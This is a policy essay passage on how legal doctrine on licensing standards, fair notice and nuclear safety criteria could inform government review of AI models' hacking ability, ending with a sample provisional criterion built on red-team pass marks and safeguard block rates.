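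Lawson and Postell (2024) call the usual interpretation of the 1947 decision "a serious overreading". They think that agencies raise serious constitutional questions when they make law by deciding cases, and that courts should start from a presumption against the practice. They acknowledge that this is not the conventional view.

### Licences without ascertainable standards

Lola Hornsby applied for a licence to open a liquor store in Atlanta. She claimed to have met every stated requirement, but the mayor and aldermen turned her down without giving a reason. She also alleged that an applicant needed the approval of one or both of the ward's aldermen. In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that applicants must be able to find out what standards they have to meet. If the trial court found that Atlanta had no standards, it had to stop the city from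 refusing licences until the city adopted some.

Judge Jones dissented, partly because he feared a flood of applications that the city could not refuse. He would have preferred to stop the city from issuing licences until it had standards. A few extra liquor stores may be tolerable while officials write their rules, but the majority's remedy would be much riskier for an AI model that could break into a power company's computers. Under the dissent's remedy, though, officials could keep every new model off the market by never finishing their criteria.

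Housing applicants won a similar ruling in *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968). According to the Second Circuit's opinion, the authority received about 90,000 applications a year and could accept about 10,000 families. The applicants alleged that it did not publish most of its admission rules, never considered many applications, and let every application expire after two years. Yet the authority had to use an objective scoring system for federally aided projects, which were about half of the total. Birath's *Judicial Review of Public Housing Admissions* explains that the court followed *Hornsby* and held that officials must choose among applicants by "ascertainable standards".

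Both appeals courts let the applicants continue their lawsuits and try to prove their claims, but neither struck down the system it reviewed. The requirement is also fairly easy to meet. According to a later ruling, *Atlanta Bowling Center, Inc. v. Allen*, a standard is good enough if an applicant could reasonably expect officials to consider the factors they used, even if poor drafting leaves much room for interpretation. On that reasoning, an AI agency might satisfy the courts by listing hacking ability and the strength of safeguards as factors, without setting a pass mark.

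Courts demand more when a licence affects speech. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper vending boxes on public property. He had to explain a refusal, and he could attach any conditions he considered necessary and reasonable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this gave him too much discretion. A newspaper that needed a new permit every year might avoid criticising the mayor even if he never asked it to. A judge would also struggle to tell an honest refusal from a biased one, because the mayor could make up a respectable reason afterwards.

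The city argued that the mayor would refuse permits only for reasons of health, safety or welfare. The Court replied that the city had to make such limits explicit in the law, in a binding interpretation or through well-established practice. The mayor had to give reasons, and applicants could appeal to the city council, but the Court found these safeguards insufficient. An AI developer that returns to the same officials with every new model may feel the same pressure as the newspaper. But the ruling covers only laws closely connected to expression, and it is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as expression. The judges who ruled for Bernstein treated encryption source code as expression, but their court later withdrew the opinion.

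### Penalties without fair notice

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can fine American broadcasters for indecent programmes. Its 2001 guidance treated brief, isolated material more leniently than repeated material. In 2002 the singer Cher swore once on a live Fox broadcast, and in 2003 an ABC police drama showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. The FCC changed its policy in 2004 and applied the new one to both broadcasts. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, or nearly $1.24 million in total.

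In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's decisions against the broadcasters because they had not had fair notice. The FCC had previously called 30 seconds of similar nudity "very brief" and let it pass. The FCC had not fined Fox and had promised not to hold the incidents against the company later, but the Court did not consider this enough, because the law still allowed the FCC to count them as earlier offences and its published criticism could damage Fox's reputation.

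An agency can therefore apply a new standard in the case that first reveals the need for it, as the SEC did, but its legal position is weak if it fines a company for something its earlier policy appeared to permit. The Fable 5 order falls between the two. Officials reportedly approved the model and then restricted it days later, which resembles the FCC's change of policy. But they required a licence for future access and did not fine Anthropic for the launch.

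### Why a voluntary review may escape these limits

Executive Order 14409 avoids most of these problems because it does not create a licence. A developer that joins the review has not applied for permission, so it has no refusal to challenge under *Hornsby*. The order also does not impose fines that would require fair notice. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the classified criteria also do not go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard.

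Courts sometimes treat official advice as compulsion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but its notices had the same effect. An AI developer could make a similar argument if officials threatened export controls to make it delay a release. It would have to prove the threat, persuade the court that its model was protected expression, and sue the officials who would review its next model.

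The government has more legal freedom when it uses export controls openly than under an ordinary licensing law, because the 2018 export-control law exempts the department's decisions from the main federal statute on agency procedure and judicial review. A company could still bring constitutional claims, as Ralls did over its wind farms, but even if it won, the court might order only a fairer hearing.

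### How nuclear regulators moved from cases to criteria

The United States licensed nuclear reactors for 17 years before it adopted general design criteria. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to make sure that private reactors gave "adequate protection" to the public, but did not define the phrase. The AEC had an old rule of thumb that the distance in miles between a reactor and the public should be 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts, or about 17 miles for a large reactor of 3,000 megawatts. Companies wanted to build much closer to their customers, so they offered to enclose reactors in strong containment buildings. Officials decided case by case how much distance a containment building could replace.

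In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be confident that Fermi 1, a reactor proposed near Detroit, would be safe at its site. The commission let construction begin anyway and postponed the final safety decision until the company applied to operate the plant. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1961. Two dissenting justices worried that officials would find it hard to refuse a reactor on which a company had already spent millions. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of its fuel melted, but the accident did not release dangerous amounts of radiation.

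The early cases taught officials about risks they might have missed if they had written criteria in 1954. While reviewing much larger reactors in 1966, the AEC's advisers realised that a melting core might break through the containment building. Containment could therefore no longer fully replace distance from populated areas, and emergency core cooling became much more important. The AEC published draft design criteria in 1965 and 1967 and adopted the final version in 1971. Even the final criteria were mostly general standards rather than exact rules, such as a requirement for "abundant" emergency cooling.

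The AEC also adopted a provisional limit. Its interim criteria of June 1971 required companies to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F after a loss of coolant. Critics challenged the science in long public hearings, and at the end of 1973 the agency lowered the limit to 2,200°F. Because the provisional limit was specific, reviewers could apply it while critics challenged it.

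The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, did not settle on numerical safety goals until 1986. Under the first, the risk that someone living near a plant will die promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. If other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit is 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Koessler and colleagues explain that regulators use the goals mainly to judge whether they need new general requirements, not to pass or fail each plant.

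When the criteria were issued in 1971, companies were already running or building dozens of reactors, and changing a finished plant is expensive. In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirmed that it would not apply the criteria to plants with earlier construction permits. It relied instead on its individual safety reviews of those plants. Utilities complained that requirements changed during construction. These changes raised their costs, as did inflation and high interest rates.

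Written criteria did not prevent every problem. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled emergency cooling systems. The plant's first permits predated the 1971 criteria, but those criteria would only have required its designers to minimise fires. The detailed rule on fire protection came in 1980. Operators kept the Browns Ferry reactors from melting, and no American is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor. The late criteria therefore seem to have done more harm through added expense and uneven protection than through deaths. Regulators of AI may have less time to learn, because a company can release a model to millions of people in a day, while a reactor takes years to build.

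### Who writes the test and who applies it

NASA's booster manager imposed a launch constraint and then waived it six times. A different official might have been less willing to waive it. An October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would bring outside assessors into the National Security Agency's classified tests of AI models. The assessors would come from federally funded research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Because these centres face limits on outside work, they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. Government officials would still make the final decision, and a civilian standards agency would publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner.

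Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The centres' independence from the government is more doubtful, since the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, pays for much of their work. The proposal also addresses which models the review covers. An outside assessor could find that the agency had miscounted a model's successful attacks, but could not judge whether the number was too high unless someone had set a limit.

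Separating the people who write a test from those who run it can also slow learning. The people who run a test discover its mistakes first, as the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion did when they read the agents' records. If the test's writers worked elsewhere, they would need regular reports from the people using it and the power to correct it quickly.

### Numerical limits on risk

A government could also begin by deciding how much harm it will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues argue that officials could then use the same limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, instead of accidentally being stricter about one than the other. They also argue that companies would find it harder to look at a finished estimate and then decide that it was acceptable.

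Suppose officials will accept one additional serious cyberattack every 20 years because of a new model. They estimate that 100 criminal groups a year will try to misuse it, and that a group that gets past the safeguards has a 1% chance of carrying out a serious attack. Without safeguards, they would expect one attack a year. The safeguards must therefore stop 95% of the groups to keep harm within the officials' limit, and testers can measure whether they do.

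How effective the safeguards must be depends heavily on the estimates. If 1,000 groups attempt an attack, the safeguards must stop 99.5% of them. Intelligence agencies know more about the groups, while developers know more about the model, so neither can make a good estimate alone. A developer would also have a reason to choose low figures. Asking separate experts about each step of an attack would make it harder for anyone to adjust the estimates to reach a desired total.

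Other industries have no obvious limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable frequencies for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. They recommend that, for now, risk limits guide the choice of capability thresholds and companies make most release decisions with those thresholds. This is reasonable while the estimates are so poor. The calculation is still useful, because anyone who thinks 95% is too low can say which of the three assumptions they reject.

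### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

The senators who wrote to the administration in August asked how it chose its restrictions and whether companies could appeal. Explanations and appeals both work much better when there is a criterion. In Lakewood, neither the newspaper nor the council had a standard to compare the mayor's reasons with. In an AI review, an appeals panel could check whether officials had counted the test results correctly and applied the published pass mark, but if there were no pass mark, it could only replace their judgment with its own.

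Officials could publish only a summary of their reasons and give the developer the details in confidence, to avoid revealing how to attack a model. An appeal needs a short deadline, because a developer that wins after six months may have an obsolete model. An appeal panel would make more mistakes if it had to decide quickly, so it should probably correct only clear errors.

A criterion with an expiry date suits a field where officials expect to be wrong. It also makes drift easier to notice, since someone has to sign the next version and explain what changed. But officials may renew an old test out of habit, and companies may lobby for it to lapse. Developers could also rush a model through review just before a stricter version takes effect. Officials can limit this by applying the version in force on the day of release, though developers would then need several weeks' notice of any change.

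### A one-page provisional criterion

The example criterion below is for a review of hacking ability. It applies to any model the National Security Agency has found to be covered, and its numbers are starting points.

| Item | Provisional answer | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would general release let attackers who are not experts break into well-defended systems they could not break into before? | Nothing |
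| Comparison point | What such attackers can do with AI tools on sale on January 1, 2027 | The list of test tasks, all of which people with those tools failed |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | Nothing |
| Pass mark | Showing, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of testers can get the model to complete a listed task within 20 hours, with its safeguards on | The methods that worked |
| Limit on false alarms | Safeguards block no more than 2% of ordinary security work | The sample of requests |
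| Roles | A civilian agency writes the test, a research centre runs it, and a third official decides | The testers' names |
| Deadline | 30 days after the developer hands over the model and its own results | Nothing |
| Default if time runs out | Vetted customers get the model at once, and everyone else 30 days later unless officials refuse in writing | The customers' names |
| Reasons and appeal | A written decision, with an appeal that takes at most 10 days | Technical details and intelligence |
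| Expiry | December 31, 2027 | Nothing |

Without a new law, officials could use this page only to decide when to ask a developer to wait, but the request would still be clearer than the one OpenAI received for GPT-5.6.

The comparison point stays fixed for a year, which prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. When the criterion expires, officials would have to choose a new comparison date openly and explain how much additional risk they were accepting.

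The pass mark is based on how many testers succeed rather than how many requests do, because a determined attacker keeps trying. It uses the 95% figure from the calculation above. With 60 testers, a model passes only if none of them succeeds. Larger trials can allow a few successes and still give the same confidence, so they wrongly fail fewer good models.

| Testers | Successes allowed | Chance of refusing a model that only 1% of such testers could misuse |
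|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 24% |
| 181 | 4 | 4% |

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford the largest trial, which would take about 3,600 hours of testing. Finding 181 skilled testers within 30 days could be harder. The calculation also assumes that testers work independently, but real attackers share their methods, so one published bypass could help thousands of them. The criterion would need a separate rule for flaws found after release, perhaps using the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted, once someone decides which scores require action.

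If officials don't decide in time, the default is a compromise in which vetted customers get the model first, so defenders can use it while officials take another month to finish. Automatic approval would put the public at risk whenever reviewers were busy, as it did under the 1938 drug law, which let a product go on sale after 60 days unless officials acted. Automatic refusal could let an understaffed office block a model without ever considering it, much as the New York housing authority let applications expire. Officials may come to rely on the extra month, so they should publish how often they use it.

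The model from the earlier example completes 6 of 10 hacking tasks and blocks 97% of dangerous requests, but neither figure is enough to determine the result of this review. If each tester made 100 independent attempts, and any unblocked request was enough to complete a task, about 95% of testers would succeed and the model would fail. To pass under these assumptions, its safeguards would have to block about 99.95% of dangerous requests. A somewhat lower rate might be enough in practice, because one answer is rarely sufficient for a whole attack.

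Perhaps no developer could meet that mark without blocking more than 2% of ordinary security work. Officials would find out whether this is true from the first few trials. They could then relax one of the limits or allow such models only for vetted customers, and publish the change before reviewing the next model.
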